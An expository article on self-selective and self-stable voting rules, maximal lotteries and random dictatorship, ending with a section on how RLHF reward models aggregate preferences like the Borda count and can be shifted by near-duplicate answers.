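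A positive answer is possible if only some profiles can occur. In *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera and Kerman allow only profiles with a Condorcet winner, and require the vote over rules to have one too. They prove that the Condorcet rule is then the only unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule that is universally self-selective. Any other rule with these properties would have to follow the majority when there are two options, but at some profile it would fail to pick the Condorcet winner. A majority there would prefer the Condorcet rule, so if it were used to decide between itself and the Condorcet rule, it would choose the Condorcet rule.

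## Since 2002: weaker tests of whether a rule is stable

The Condorcet rule passes Koray's test only because Hermida-Rivera and Kerman restrict voters' preferences. Other researchers have weakened the test by letting voters judge rules before they know the options, or by requiring only that at least one rule on a list picks itself. Hermida-Rivera's *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (2025) allows rules that choose by lottery. Each of these changes lets more rules pass but has a drawback.

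### Profiles with a strong Condorcet winner

The theorem about the Condorcet rule assumes that there is a strong Condorcet winner, meaning an option that more than half of all voters prefer to each of the others. When nobody ranks options as equal, this is the same as beating every other option in a majority vote. An option that ties with another does not qualify, even if it never loses. In Şenocak's four-voter example, b is such an option because it ties with both a and c.

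One step of the proof in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* resembles May's theorem but does not assume monotonicity. It shows that a unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule that always picks itself must follow the majority when there are two options. Suppose that two of five voters prefer x to y, three prefer y to x, and the rule picks x. Suppose also that an option z is then added, which everyone ranks below y.

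| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | y | z |
| 1 | y | x | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |

A unanimous rule that always picks itself satisfies independence of losing options and always picks a Pareto optimal option, so it cannot pick z. If it picked y, then y would still win after z was removed, but the rule picks x from x and y. It must therefore pick x, which still wins when y is removed. So the rule picks x over z when three voters prefer x and two prefer z, but also picks x over y when two voters prefer x and three prefer y. An anonymous and neutral rule cannot do both.

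Hermida-Rivera and Kerman see the theorem as further support for majority rule. They cite a 2008 result by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who showed that majority rule satisfies five conditions over a wider range of preferences than any other voting rule. The conditions include anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition.

However, the theorem does not help a group choose between Condorcet rules, because they differ only at the profiles the theorem excludes. A group adopting a rule for future decisions cannot be sure that every decision will have a Condorcet winner, so it still has to decide what to do about cycles.

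### Options on a line

A Condorcet winner always exists if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of their favourite. Suppose five councillors are setting a speed limit and their favourites are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h. The median, 40, beats every lower limit because three councillors want 40 or more, and every higher limit because three want 40 or less. So no majority will replace a rule that picks the median with one that picks anything else.

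More rules pass if they can use the order of the options. One example is the rule that picks the second-lowest favourite, which is 30 here. To apply it to a list of rules, the group arranges the rules by the speed limits they pick. The councillors who want 20 and 30 prefer 30 to any higher limit, so at least two councillors favour rules that pick 30 or less. The councillor who wants 30 and the three who want higher limits prefer 30 to any lower limit, so at most one councillor favours a rule that picks less than 30. The second-lowest favourite rule on the list therefore also picks 30, and the original rule picks itself if voters break ties in its favour.

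The same argument applies to rules that choose the lowest favourite, the highest, or any position in between. Except for the median, these rules are not neutral, because reversing the line changes the result.

Unel's 1999 thesis had already used single-peaked preferences to find non-dictatorial rules that pass. Mihir Bhattacharya returned to such preferences in *Constitutionally consistent voting rules over single-peaked domains* (2019). The restriction is plausible for a speed limit or a tax rate, but it requires every voter to place the options in the same order along a line, and one exception can cause a cycle. If three voters rank a b c, b c a and c a b, the first two rankings are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, but the third is not.

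### Judging a rule before the options are known

Koray's test assumes that voters know which option each rule would pick. This is reasonable for a committee with one decision to make, but a country that adopts an electoral system will use it for decisions nobody can foresee. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000; journal version 2004) consider voters who know only how likely they are to favour future reforms. Each decision is between the status quo and a reform, and a voting rule is the number of votes a reform needs to pass. Douglas Rae took a similar approach to voting rules in 1969.

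A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold gets enough votes to replace it when the group uses the current threshold to decide. Suppose a group has five members. Three are open-minded, and each independently favours any given reform with probability one half. The other two are cautious and oppose every reform. Each member wants the highest possible chance that the group's decision matches their own view.

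| Votes needed for a reform | Chance that an open-minded member gets their way | Chance that a cautious member gets their way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 or 5 | 50% | 100% |

With a threshold of two, for example, an open-minded member who favours a reform needs at least one of the other two open-minded members to support it, which has a probability of three quarters. If the member opposes the reform, it fails unless both of the others favour it, so the probability that it fails is also three quarters.

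Simple majority, a threshold of three, is not self-stable here. The three open-minded members prefer a threshold of two, and their votes are enough to adopt it. But two votes are then enough to change the rule again, so the cautious members can raise the threshold to five. After that, the open-minded members cannot lower it, because they have only three votes. Only thresholds of four and five are self-stable, and no reform can pass under either.

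This group has a self-stable threshold, but Barbera and Jackson prove that some groups have none if the same threshold applies to reforms and to changes of the rule. To fix this, they propose a constitution with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing that threshold. They use "constitution" more narrowly than Koray and Slinko do. If the five members need three votes for a reform and four to change that number, the constitution is self-stable. Three members would like to lower the threshold for reforms and two would like to raise it, but neither side has four votes.

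A self-stable constitution of this kind always exists. A group can set the ordinary threshold at one member's favourite level and require unanimity to change it, since that member will never vote for a change. But stability may be weak evidence of a rule's quality. If the five members need four votes to change the ordinary threshold, thresholds of two, three, four and five are all self-stable, while a threshold of one is not because all five members prefer two. The members still have to settle their disagreement about how easy reform should be.

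Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim later extended the model to rules that give some voters more weight than others. Daeyoung Jeong and Kim extended it to voters who already know their own preferences when they choose a rule, and to voters who also know everyone else's. The last case is closest to Koray's, although the model still has only two options.

### How often familiar rules fail

A rule that fails at some profile may still pass at nearly all others. In the 2010 working paper *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, Diss, Louichi and colleagues studied how often failures occur when a group chooses between plurality, the Borda count and veto (which they call "antiplurality"). They call a set of rules stable if, at every profile, at least one rule in the set picks itself, which is a much weaker condition than requiring a particular rule to pick itself.

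Their model has three options, and so six possible rankings. They assume that every way of distributing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. For 41 voters, there are 1,370,754 such distributions. Each pattern of winners corresponds to a set of linear inequalities, so finding its probability means counting the distributions that satisfy those inequalities. The results below are for very large electorates.

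| Rules that pick the same option | Share of cases | Share of all cases in which no rule picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 52.3% | 0% |
| Borda and plurality | 30.1% | 1.8% |
| Borda and veto | 16.4% | 0% |
| None | 1.2% | 0% |

With three options, whenever plurality and veto choose the same option, the Borda count chooses it too. An option's Borda score is then the number of ballots that rank it first plus the number that do not rank it last, so an option that leads on both counts also has the highest Borda score.

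At least one rule picks itself in 98.17 per cent of cases. But in more than half of all cases the three rules pick the same option, so voters have nothing to choose between. In about 3.8 per cent of the cases where the rules disagree, no rule picks itself.

Diss and colleagues also give an example in which all three rules fail.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a | b | c |
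| 10 | a | c | b |
| 10 | c | a | b |
| 8 | c | b | a |
| 3 | b | c | a |

Option a wins under plurality with 20 first places to c's 18, and under the Borda count with 50 points to c's 49. Veto picks c, which has 10 last places to a's 11 and b's 20. The 21 of 41 voters who prefer c to a therefore rank veto first and are indifferent between the other two rules. The other 20 voters rank veto last.

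Diss and colleagues let rules that tie on a ballot share the points for the places they occupy. Veto then wins under plurality, with 21 points to ten each for the other two rules, and under the Borda count, with 42 points to 40.5 each. But veto does not pick itself, because it has 20 last places, while the 21 voters who like it best split their last places equally between plurality and the Borda count, which have 10.5 each. More generally, when plurality and the Borda count pick one option and veto picks another, none of the three rules picks itself if between a third and a half of the voters prefer the first option.

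These failures depend on how ties are treated. In Koray's test, voters may break ties in a rule's favour. If all 41 voters place the Borda count above plurality, the Borda count gets 61 points to veto's 42 and picks itself. More generally, when the Borda count and plurality pick the same option and veto picks another, the Borda count passes Koray's test if more than a third of the voters prefer its winner, and veto passes if fewer than a third do. Diss and colleagues tried a second treatment of ties, in which all three rules reduce to a majority vote whenever two of them pick the same option. The set is then always stable, because a rule the majority prefers picks itself.

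The figure of 98.17 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on one treatment of ties and on an assumption about voters that real electorates may not satisfy. It also does not mean that the rule a group already uses will pick itself 98 per cent of the time, because the rule that passes may be one of the other two.

Mostapha Diss also examined whether self-selection makes honest voting more likely. Koray had linked the two for rules that choose themselves whatever the voters' preferences, which ordinary rules do not. Diss (2013), in *Strategic manipulability of self-selective social choice rules*, calculated how often a voter or a coalition could gain by voting insincerely under plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests. With three options, the probability falls sharply when the rule must also pick itself.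 The Borda count is the most vulnerable to coalitions, while plurality is more vulnerable to individual voters once the number of voters exceeds a threshold. The reduction applies only when a group's preferences lead the rule to pick itself.

### Families of rules, collective rankings and endless votes

Koray and Şenocak's *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) tests a family of rules rather than a single rule. A family is selection-closed if each member, when used to choose a rule, picks a member of the family, though not necessarily itself. A group might accept this weaker requirement if it regarded several rules as equally legitimate. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman report in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* that the weaker requirement does not avoid Koray's impossibility result.

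In the ten-voter cycle, Plurality and Ranked Pairs both pick A, but six voters prefer C to A, and one version of single transferable vote picks C. Both rules would choose that version over themselves, so a family made up of these two rules is not selection-closed.

In *Hyper-stable social welfare functions* (2016), Jean Lainé, Ali Özkes and Remzi Sanver proposed a test for rules that produce a collective ranking instead of a single winner. The test derives each voter's preferences over all possible collective rankings from that voter's own ranking of the options. For example, a voter might prefer rankings that disagree with their own on fewer pairs of options. The rule is hyper-stable if, when applied to these preferences, it ranks its original collective ranking first.

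Ranking options by their number of first places fails this test. Suppose two voters rank a b c, two rank a c b and three rank b c a. Option a has four first places, b has three and c has none, so the collective ranking is a b c. If the voters then vote on the six possible rankings, each puts their own first. The ranking b c a gets three first places, while a b c and a c b get two each, so b c a wins. The supporters of a have split their vote between two similar rankings, much as they might between two clones.

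A group that votes on its voting rule also needs a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that one, and so on. Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita argue in *A Society Can Always Decide How to Decide: A Proof* (2023) that a group can still reach a decision. Sometimes the group needs no further votes. In the 19-voter profile, for example, plurality and the runoff both pick the runoff if they are the only rules available, so it makes no difference which of them the group uses to choose the rule.

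If the Borda count and a Condorcet rule are also available, all four rules pick themselves. If voters then choose a rule for choosing the rule, they face the same four outcomes, as they do in every vote above that. So a proof that covers all cases needs more than repeated votes with the same rules and preferences.

### When people value the rule itself

All these tests assume that voters care only about results, which economists call consequentialism. Koray's voters compare the options the rules pick, and Barbera and Jackson's voters compare their chances of getting their way. Diss and colleagues name Nicolas Houy as one of the main researchers who reject this assumption. A voter may support majority rule because it treats people equally, even if another rule would produce a result they prefer.

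Houy's thesis, *On the stability of procedures and constitutions in social choice theory* (2005), also questions the sharp distinction between options and rules. People rarely choose between complete descriptions of how the world will be. They often make intermediate decisions about how later decisions will be made. For example, a person who votes on a constitution is choosing a procedure, and may have views about it without knowing what it will lead to.

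If voters may rank rules in any order, even dictatorship can fail to pick itself, because a dictator may prefer democracy. Diss and colleagues give the example of Spain, where the king asked for a new, democratic constitution after General Franco's death. When any ranking is allowed, no unanimous rule can pick itself at every profile of preferences over rules, because all voters may rank another rule first.

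A weaker test is whether at least one rule on a list picks itself. In *On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules* (2010), Diss and Merlin apply this test, again to plurality, the Borda count and veto. They start from voters' preferences over the rules and derive the probability that at least one rule picks itself under impartial culture, the assumption that every ranking is equally likely for each voter.

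All three rules can fail even if no voter is indifferent. Suppose that three voters rank veto first, plurality second and the Borda count third, and that a fourth voter has the opposite ranking. Plurality and the Borda count both pick veto. Veto picks plurality, the only rule that nobody ranks last. This could not happen if there were three options and the voters cared only about results. For no voter to be indifferent, each rule would have to pick a different option, and each would then pick itself.

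Houy's objection limits where the theorems apply but does not refute them, since their assumption is explicit. They are poorly suited to a referendum on an electoral system, where voters may care about fairness as much as about who wins.

The objection also affects the connection with cloning. Rules that pick the same option are clones only because voters are indifferent between them. Suppose that plurality and a dictatorship both pick a, while the Borda count picks b. A voter who slightly prefers a to b but strongly dislikes dictatorship may rank plurality first, the Borda count second and the dictatorship third. Plurality and the dictatorship are then not clones, although they pick the same option.

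## Since 2016: lotteries that resist cloning or keep themselves

Apart from some tie-breaks, the rules so far are deterministic. A voting rule can instead return a lottery, which gives each option a probability, and the group then draws the winner at random using those probabilities. This removes the conflict between anonymity and neutrality, because when two voters disagree about two options, each option can have a probability of one half. Lotteries also allow combinations of properties that deterministic rules can't have. Two examples are maximal lotteries, which resist cloning in the strong sense of composition consistency, and uniform random dictatorship, which passes a version of Koray's test without giving one voter all the power.

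### A lottery that no other lottery beats

In the ten-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The following table gives each option's majority margin over each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 0 |

Every option loses to some other option, but a lottery can avoid this. Suppose the group draws one option from lottery p and another from lottery q, and then votes between the two. The expected margin of p over q is the average of the margins in the table, weighted by the probability of each pair. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin over every other lottery is zero or more. It is enough to check p against each single option, since q is only a mixture of these. If A, B and C have probabilities a, b and c, the conditions are:

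- Against A, 2c − 4b must not be negative, so c is at least 2b.
- Against B, 4a − 4c must not be negative, so a is at least c.
- Against C, 4b − 2a must not be negative, so 2b is at least a.

Together these make a, c and 2b equal. The probabilities must add up to 1, so A and C each have 0.4 and B has 0.2. In a three-way cycle like this one, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the lowest probability because the contest between A and C is the closest.

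The table also defines a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option beats the other's receives the margin. A maximal lottery is an optimal random strategy for this game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, and linear programming finds one quickly. Germain Kreweras considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, so b is certain to win in the 19-voter profile.

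Uniform random dictatorship is simpler. The group draws one voter uniformly at random, and that voter's first choice wins. In the ten-voter cycle, A wins with probability 0.4, and B and C with probability 0.3 each. In the 19-voter profile, the most likely winner is d, with probability 6/19, although 13 voters rank it last.

### Splitting an option in two

Suppose clones A1 and A2 replace A in the ten-voter cycle. Three of A's four supporters prefer A2 to A1, and the other seven voters prefer A1.

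| | A1 | A2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uniform random dictatorship in two stages | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under both rules, the clones together keep A's probability of 0.4. The clones have the same margins against B and C, so for a maximal lottery only their combined probability matters in those contests. Under random dictatorship, a voter who ranked A first now ranks one of its clones first. Both rules therefore satisfy the natural form of Tideman's axiom for lotteries, which requires that cloning an option leave the other options' probabilities unchanged.

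Composition consistency also determines how the clones divide their share. Each clone must get the probability of the whole set multiplied by the probability the clone would have if only the set were on the ballot. A1 beats A2 by seven votes to three, so the maximal lottery gives A1 the set's entire probability of 0.4. Random dictatorship would give A1 a probability of 0.7 in a vote between the clones alone, so composition consistency requires 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 in the full vote, but A1 gets only 0.1.

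Two voters are enough to show this failure. If one ranks a1 first, a2 second and b third, and the other ranks them in reverse, random dictatorship elects a1 with probability one half. In the staged vote, the clone set wins with probability one half, and a1 then wins within it with probability one half, so a1's overall probability is one quarter. As with single transferable vote, one can defend the ordinary result because it lets the supporters of the clone set choose between its members.

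### Why two conditions single out maximal lotteries

The main theorem of *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, which Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig published in 2016, is that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency, given some background assumptions. Population consistency requires that if two separate electorates both choose a lottery, the combined electorate also chooses it. (A rule may return several lotteries when there are ties.) The main background assumptions are that the rule is continuous, that ties are rare, and that when there is only one voter and two options, the voter's preferred option wins.

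No rule that returns only an option or a set of tied options can satisfy both the condition on merged electorates and the condition on clones if it rarely produces ties. Plurality and the Borda count satisfy only the first. The rule that declares every Pareto optimal option a winner satisfies both, but it produces ties very often.

The case of two options shows what each condition contributes. Suppose some voters rank a b c and the rest rank c b a. The voters then split the same way on a against b, a against c, and b against c, so a neutral rule gives the first option in each pair the same probability, p. Both {a, b} and {b, c} are clone sets. If the staged vote treats a and b as a set, the set beats c with probability p and a then beats b with probability p, so a wins with probability p². If it treats b and c as a set, a wins with probability p. The two probabilities must be equal, so p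 is 0 or 1.

Composition consistency therefore rules out dividing the probability between two options in proportion to their support, as random dictatorship does. One option must win with certainty, unless the result is a complete tie, in which case the rule allows every lottery between them. Neutrality and continuity imply such a tie when the voters are evenly split.

The other condition determines who wins. When the electorate is evenly split, the rule accepts every lottery, including the one in which a is certain to win. It also accepts that lottery when everyone prefers a. Merging an evenly split electorate with a unanimous one can produce any majority for a, depending on their sizes, so the rule must accept a whenever a has a majority. If the rule also accepted another lottery at some majority, merging with evenly split electorates would create a tie at every smaller majority, and ties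 would no longer be rare. The rule must therefore choose the option that the majority prefers.

The proof for more options is also by contradiction. If a rule satisfied both conditions but sometimes returned a lottery that is not maximal, there would be a whole region of profiles with a Condorcet winner where the rule accepts both a certain win for that option and an even lottery over several options. This would again contradict the assumption that ties are rare.

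Maximal lotteries pass the merging test because margins add when electorates merge. If a lottery's expected margins are not negative in either electorate, they can't be negative in the two together. A variant that first cubes every margin is still composition-consistent, but it can fail the merging test with four or more options. In the ten-voter cycle, it would give A and C 8/17 each and B 1/17.

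The 2016 theorem describes an electorate by the share of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) proved it for finite electorates under weaker assumptions. They also showed that the supply of possible options must be unlimited, because if it is capped at any number from four up, other rules satisfy both conditions too. The requirement about a single voter's preference is also necessary, because a rule that reverses every ballot and then finds the maximal lotteries satisfies both conditions but elects y when the only voter prefers x to y.

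Random dictatorship also satisfies independence of clones and the merging condition, so the theorem supports maximal lotteries only for people who want composition consistency and not just independence of clones. Brandl and his co-authors offer an alternative version that requires independence of clones and the merging condition, and also that the rule elect Condorcet winners, which random dictatorship does not always do.

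### A rule that reproduces itself

For rules that use chance, Hermida-Rivera's *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* replaces Koray's test with a test of whether the rule reproduces itself as a mixture of deterministic rules. The voters never have to compare lotteries. The test has four steps:

1. Express the rule as a mixture of finitely many neutral deterministic rules, each with a fixed weight. The mixture must give the same probabilities as the original rule at every profile.
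2. Draw up a finite list of neutral deterministic rules that includes every rule in the mixture and possibly others.
3. Let the voters rank the rules on the list by the options they pick, with ties broken in some way.
4. Apply the original rule to these rankings. Each rule in the mixture must receive exactly its weight, and every other rule must receive nothing.

A rule is self-equivalent if, at every profile, some mixture passes against every such list for some way of breaking the ties.

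Uniform random dictatorship passes the test. It is a mixture of the voters' individual dictatorships, each with a weight of one tenth in the ten-voter cycle. As in Koray's test, each voter can rank their own dictatorship first, so drawing a voter at random selects each dictatorship with probability one tenth, whatever other rules are on the list.

Plurality fails, even if tied options share the probability equally. Suppose four voters rank x y z, y z x, z x y and y x z. Plurality picks y, so every rule in its mixture must also pick y. If the list also includes a rule that picks x, two of the four voters rank that rule first. No other rule can have more first places, so plurality gives the rule that picks x a positive probability when it should get none. The Borda count fails on the same profile.

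Hermida-Rivera proves that uniform random dictatorship is the only self-equivalent rule that is anonymous, neutral, efficient and monotonic. A rule is efficient if only Pareto optimal options can win. It is monotonic if an option's probability of winning never falls when ballots change but every option ranked below it on each ballot stays below it.

The proof first derives independence of losing options, which for lotteries means that removing options with zero probability leaves the other probabilities unchanged. When some of these options are removed from a profile, one can choose a list of rules on which the same number of rules pick each remaining option before and after the removal. The two ballots of rules then differ only in the rules' names and in the order within each group of rules that pick the same option. The names don't matter, by neutrality. Monotonicity ensures that the order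 within a group doesn't affect any group's total probability, because reordering one group does not change which rules are below any rule outside it. By self-equivalence, each group's total probability equals the probability of the option it picks, so the remaining options have the same probabilities at both profiles.

The next part shows that removing any options, even likely winners, never lowers the probability of those that remain. Moving the options to be removed to the bottom of every ballot doesn't lower the probability of the others, by monotonicity. The options at the bottom then have zero probability, by efficiency, and removing them changes nothing.

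The last part divides the voters into three groups that rank x y z, y z x and z x y, the kind of cycle used in the proof about dictatorship. Only the first group prefers x to z. The previous step implies that x is no more likely to be chosen here than against z alone, and a similar argument shows that it is no less likely. The same holds for y against x and for z against y. The three groups' shares of power therefore add up to 1, and the share of two groups together is the sum of their separate shares. So each voter has a fixed weight, which goes to their first choice, and anonymity makes these weights equal.

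In Koray's setting, one option had to win, so the cycle reduced the deciding group to a single voter. If a rule can assign probabilities to the options instead, the voters can share the power.

A self-equivalent rule can still select a different rule. If a group uses random dictatorship to choose a rule, the draw produces one voter's dictatorship. For a single decision this makes no difference, because the probabilities before the draw are the same. But if the group keeps the drawn rule for years, one voter makes every decision. Hermida-Rivera notes that if a rule had to choose itself with certainty, Koray's theorem would apply again.

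### Would a group keep maximal lotteries?

Maximal lotteries cannot pass Hermida-Rivera's test, because no finite mixture of deterministic rules reproduces them. In the ten-voter cycle, B has a probability of 0.2. If three clones replace B and the voters rank them in the same cyclical pattern, composition consistency gives the clone in B's position a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Replacing that clone in the same way gives 0.008, and so on. But in a finite mixture, an option's probability is either zero or at least the smallest weight given to any rule.

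This failure has little to do with what the voters want. Maximal lotteries have a similar property that concerns only outcomes. Suppose that for every option with a positive probability, at least one deterministic rule on the list picks it. The ballot of rules may then omit some options with zero probability and contain copies of others, but neither change affects an option's total probability in a maximal lottery. So when there is only one maximal lottery, using it to choose a rule gives each option the same probability as using it to choose an option directly.

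Maximal lotteries could also go on the list as a rule in their own right. Voters would then have to compare lotteries, but their rankings of the options do not always determine which lottery they prefer. Suppose the only rival in the ten-voter cycle is a rule that picks A. The four voters who rank A first prefer the rival, and the three who rank A last prefer the maximal lottery. The other three rank C first, A second and B third. Their ranking does not determine whether they prefer A for certain or a lottery that picks C with probability 0.4, A with 0.4 and B with 0.2.

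If these three voters value C at 1, A at u and B at 0, the lottery has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.4u for them. When u is below two thirds, they prefer the lottery to A, and six of the ten voters want to keep maximal lotteries. When u is above two thirds, seven want to replace them. So we can't tell whether a majority would keep maximal lotteries until we know how strongly these three voters prefer C to A.

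Uniform random dictatorship differs from the maximal lottery here only in moving 0.1 of the probability from C to B. Seven voters prefer B to C, so they prefer random dictatorship however strong their preferences are. In a vote between these two rules, maximal lotteries would follow the majority and choose random dictatorship. No lottery beats a maximal lottery in expected margin, but that margin depends on how people vote between options drawn from the two lotteries, not on which lottery they prefer. Random dictatorship would choose itself with probability 0.7.

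### What each rule gives up

| Property | Maximal lotteries | Uniform random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of clones | Yes | Yes |
| Composition-consistent | Yes | No |
| Merged electorates keep a lottery both chose | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner is certain to win | Yes | No |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonic | No | Yes |
| Strategy-proof | No | Yes |
| Self-equivalent | No | Yes |

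Allan Gibbard's work of 1977 implies that, with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only rules that are both efficient and strategy-proof. A voter can manipulate the maximal lottery in the ten-voter cycle. If one of the three voters who rank B C A submits C B A instead, B's margin over C falls from 4 to 2. The probability of B, the voter's favourite, then rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and that of A, their last choice, falls from 0.4 to 0.25, leaving C with 0.5. The voter therefore benefits however strongly they prefer one option to another. The example also shows that maximal lotteries are not monotonic, since B gained probability by moving down a ballot. But no voter can manipulate them at a profile that has a Condorcet winner.

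A drawback of random dictatorship is that if 99 out of 100 voters want x, another option still has a one per cent chance of winning. Maximal lotteries would elect x for certain.

### Objections to deciding by chance

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig accept that electing a president by lottery would be highly controversial, and that many would regard it as a failure of deliberative democracy. They point out that the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and saw the practice as characteristic of democracy, but this only shows that one society accepted it. In 1992, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover thought that the public would have to be consulted, and perhaps educated, before anyone applied maximal lotteries. Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen were more confident in 2010 and recommended the method for practical use.

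One reply is that an anonymous and neutral rule cannot avoid chance when the voters are evenly split. Maximal lotteries also use chance to resolve majority cycles, but not when there is a Condorcet winner. A review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. They become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and preferences based on distance, there was a Condorcet winner in 98 per cent of cases with three options and 59 per cent with 50 options. This reply does not apply to random dictatorship, which uses chance whenever the voters' first choices differ.

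A second objection is that a cautious voter may prefer a safe compromise to a gamble, even one with a better average result. This matters less when the group decides often, since good and bad draws tend to even out. Brandl and his co-authors give the examples of colleagues choosing where to have lunch each day and an internet radio station choosing its next song. If the group can divide what it is deciding about, it can avoid drawing lots. The probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 could then be shares of a budget or of broadcasting time.

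Lotteries can also improve the average result. Suppose voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter ranks the candidates by distance. A rule uses only the rankings, so it may elect a candidate who is much further from the voters on average than the best one. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the elected candidate's average distance to the best candidate's. Nisarg Shah reports that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, while lotteries have achieved 2.753 and then, in 2026, 2.5. A new family of lotteries lowers the figure further. These guarantees apply to the expected distance, so an individual draw can still elect a candidate who is much further away.

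People may also distrust whoever conducts the draw. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) proposes that each voter submit a whole number along with their ballot. The group adds up the numbers and divides the total by the number of voters, and the remainder determines whose first choice wins. If at least two voters choose their numbers at random, nobody can improve their chances by changing their number, and sincere voting is an equilibrium. But the method is no longer strategy-proof, because a voter who knew all the other numbers could choose one that made their own first choice win.

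## Since 2023: near-duplicate answers in the training of language models

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour using people's judgements of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

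When people disagree about which answers are better, fitting a reward model means combining their preferences, which amounts to applying a voting rule. The options are usually the answers, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) points out that they could also be question-answer pairs or the language models that wrote the answers.

### How comparisons become scores

The standard method assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), a person prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 0.69 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to two thirds.

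Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins. The method, called regularised maximum likelihood, finds the scores that minimise

−Σ p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σ r(x)²

The first sum covers every ordered pair of answers and is smallest when the scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The second sum stops the scores from growing without limit, and the positive number λ sets its strength.

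At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This gives one equation for each answer x, in which both sums cover all the answers y:

Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ · r(x)

The left side is x's total win rate, counting a comparison of x with itself as half a win. The right side is an increasing function of x's score, and the function is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher total win rate always has a higher score. Borda scores are also totals of votes in pairwise contests, so the reward model ranks answers as the Borda count would.

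Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell drew attention to this in 2023, and Procaccia and his co-authors added the exact equations. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, whose work several later authors repeated without knowing it.

The result applies to an ideal case, with enough comparisons of every pair and no restriction on the score each answer can have. A real reward model is a neural network, and adjusting it to change one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can even rank one answer above another that everyone prefers, which the Borda count never does. They also note that many developers replace the comparisons of each pair with the majority's preference before fitting the scores. The model then ranks answers by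 the number of majority contests they win, as the Copeland rule does.

### Adding copies of the worst answer

Suppose that out of every ten people, six rank three answers a b c, one ranks them b c a and three rank them c b a. Then 60 per cent prefer a to b, 60 per cent prefer a to c, and 70 per cent prefer b to c. The table below gives each answer's total win rate, leaving out its half win against itself.

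| Answers in the data | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| With one near-copy of c | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| With two near-copies of c | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Answer a starts with the highest score, but b overtakes it after two near-copies of c join the data. Nobody has changed their mind, and six people in ten still rank a first. Answer b gains because it does better against c than a does, as in the earlier example of a campaign manager who clones a third candidate under the Borda count.

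The order can change like this only if people disagree. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone values the answers in the same way and departs from those values only through random error. Under that assumption, if 60 per cent chose a over b and 70 per cent chose b over c, about 78 per cent would choose a over c. The better of two answers would have the higher win rate against every opponent, so no number of copies could put the worse one ahead. The actual figure for a over c is only 60 per cent because the four people who prefer b to a also prefer c to a.

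Replacing the comparisons with majority verdicts would keep a on top here, because a majority prefers a to each other answer. This doesn't help when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier ten-voter cycle, A, B and C each win one contest, but adding a copy of C gives B a second win and A a second defeat.

A language model tends to give a few distinct answers to a question, each in many wordings. The number of wordings that enter the data depends largely on how developers sample and filter them. Procaccia and colleagues write that accidental repetition and deliberate manipulation can both unbalance the data. A 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others had already recommended independence of clones for this setting, because a chatbot's responses may be very similar.

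### Measuring similarity by distance

Tideman's definition of a clone set requires every voter's full ranking. Developers usually have only scattered comparisons from different people, so they cannot tell whether anyone would rank a third answer between two others. Procaccia and his co-authors therefore treat each answer as a point in a space and use the distance between points. They assume that, for any one person, the values of two answers differ by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. For texts, the points can be embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts are usually close together.

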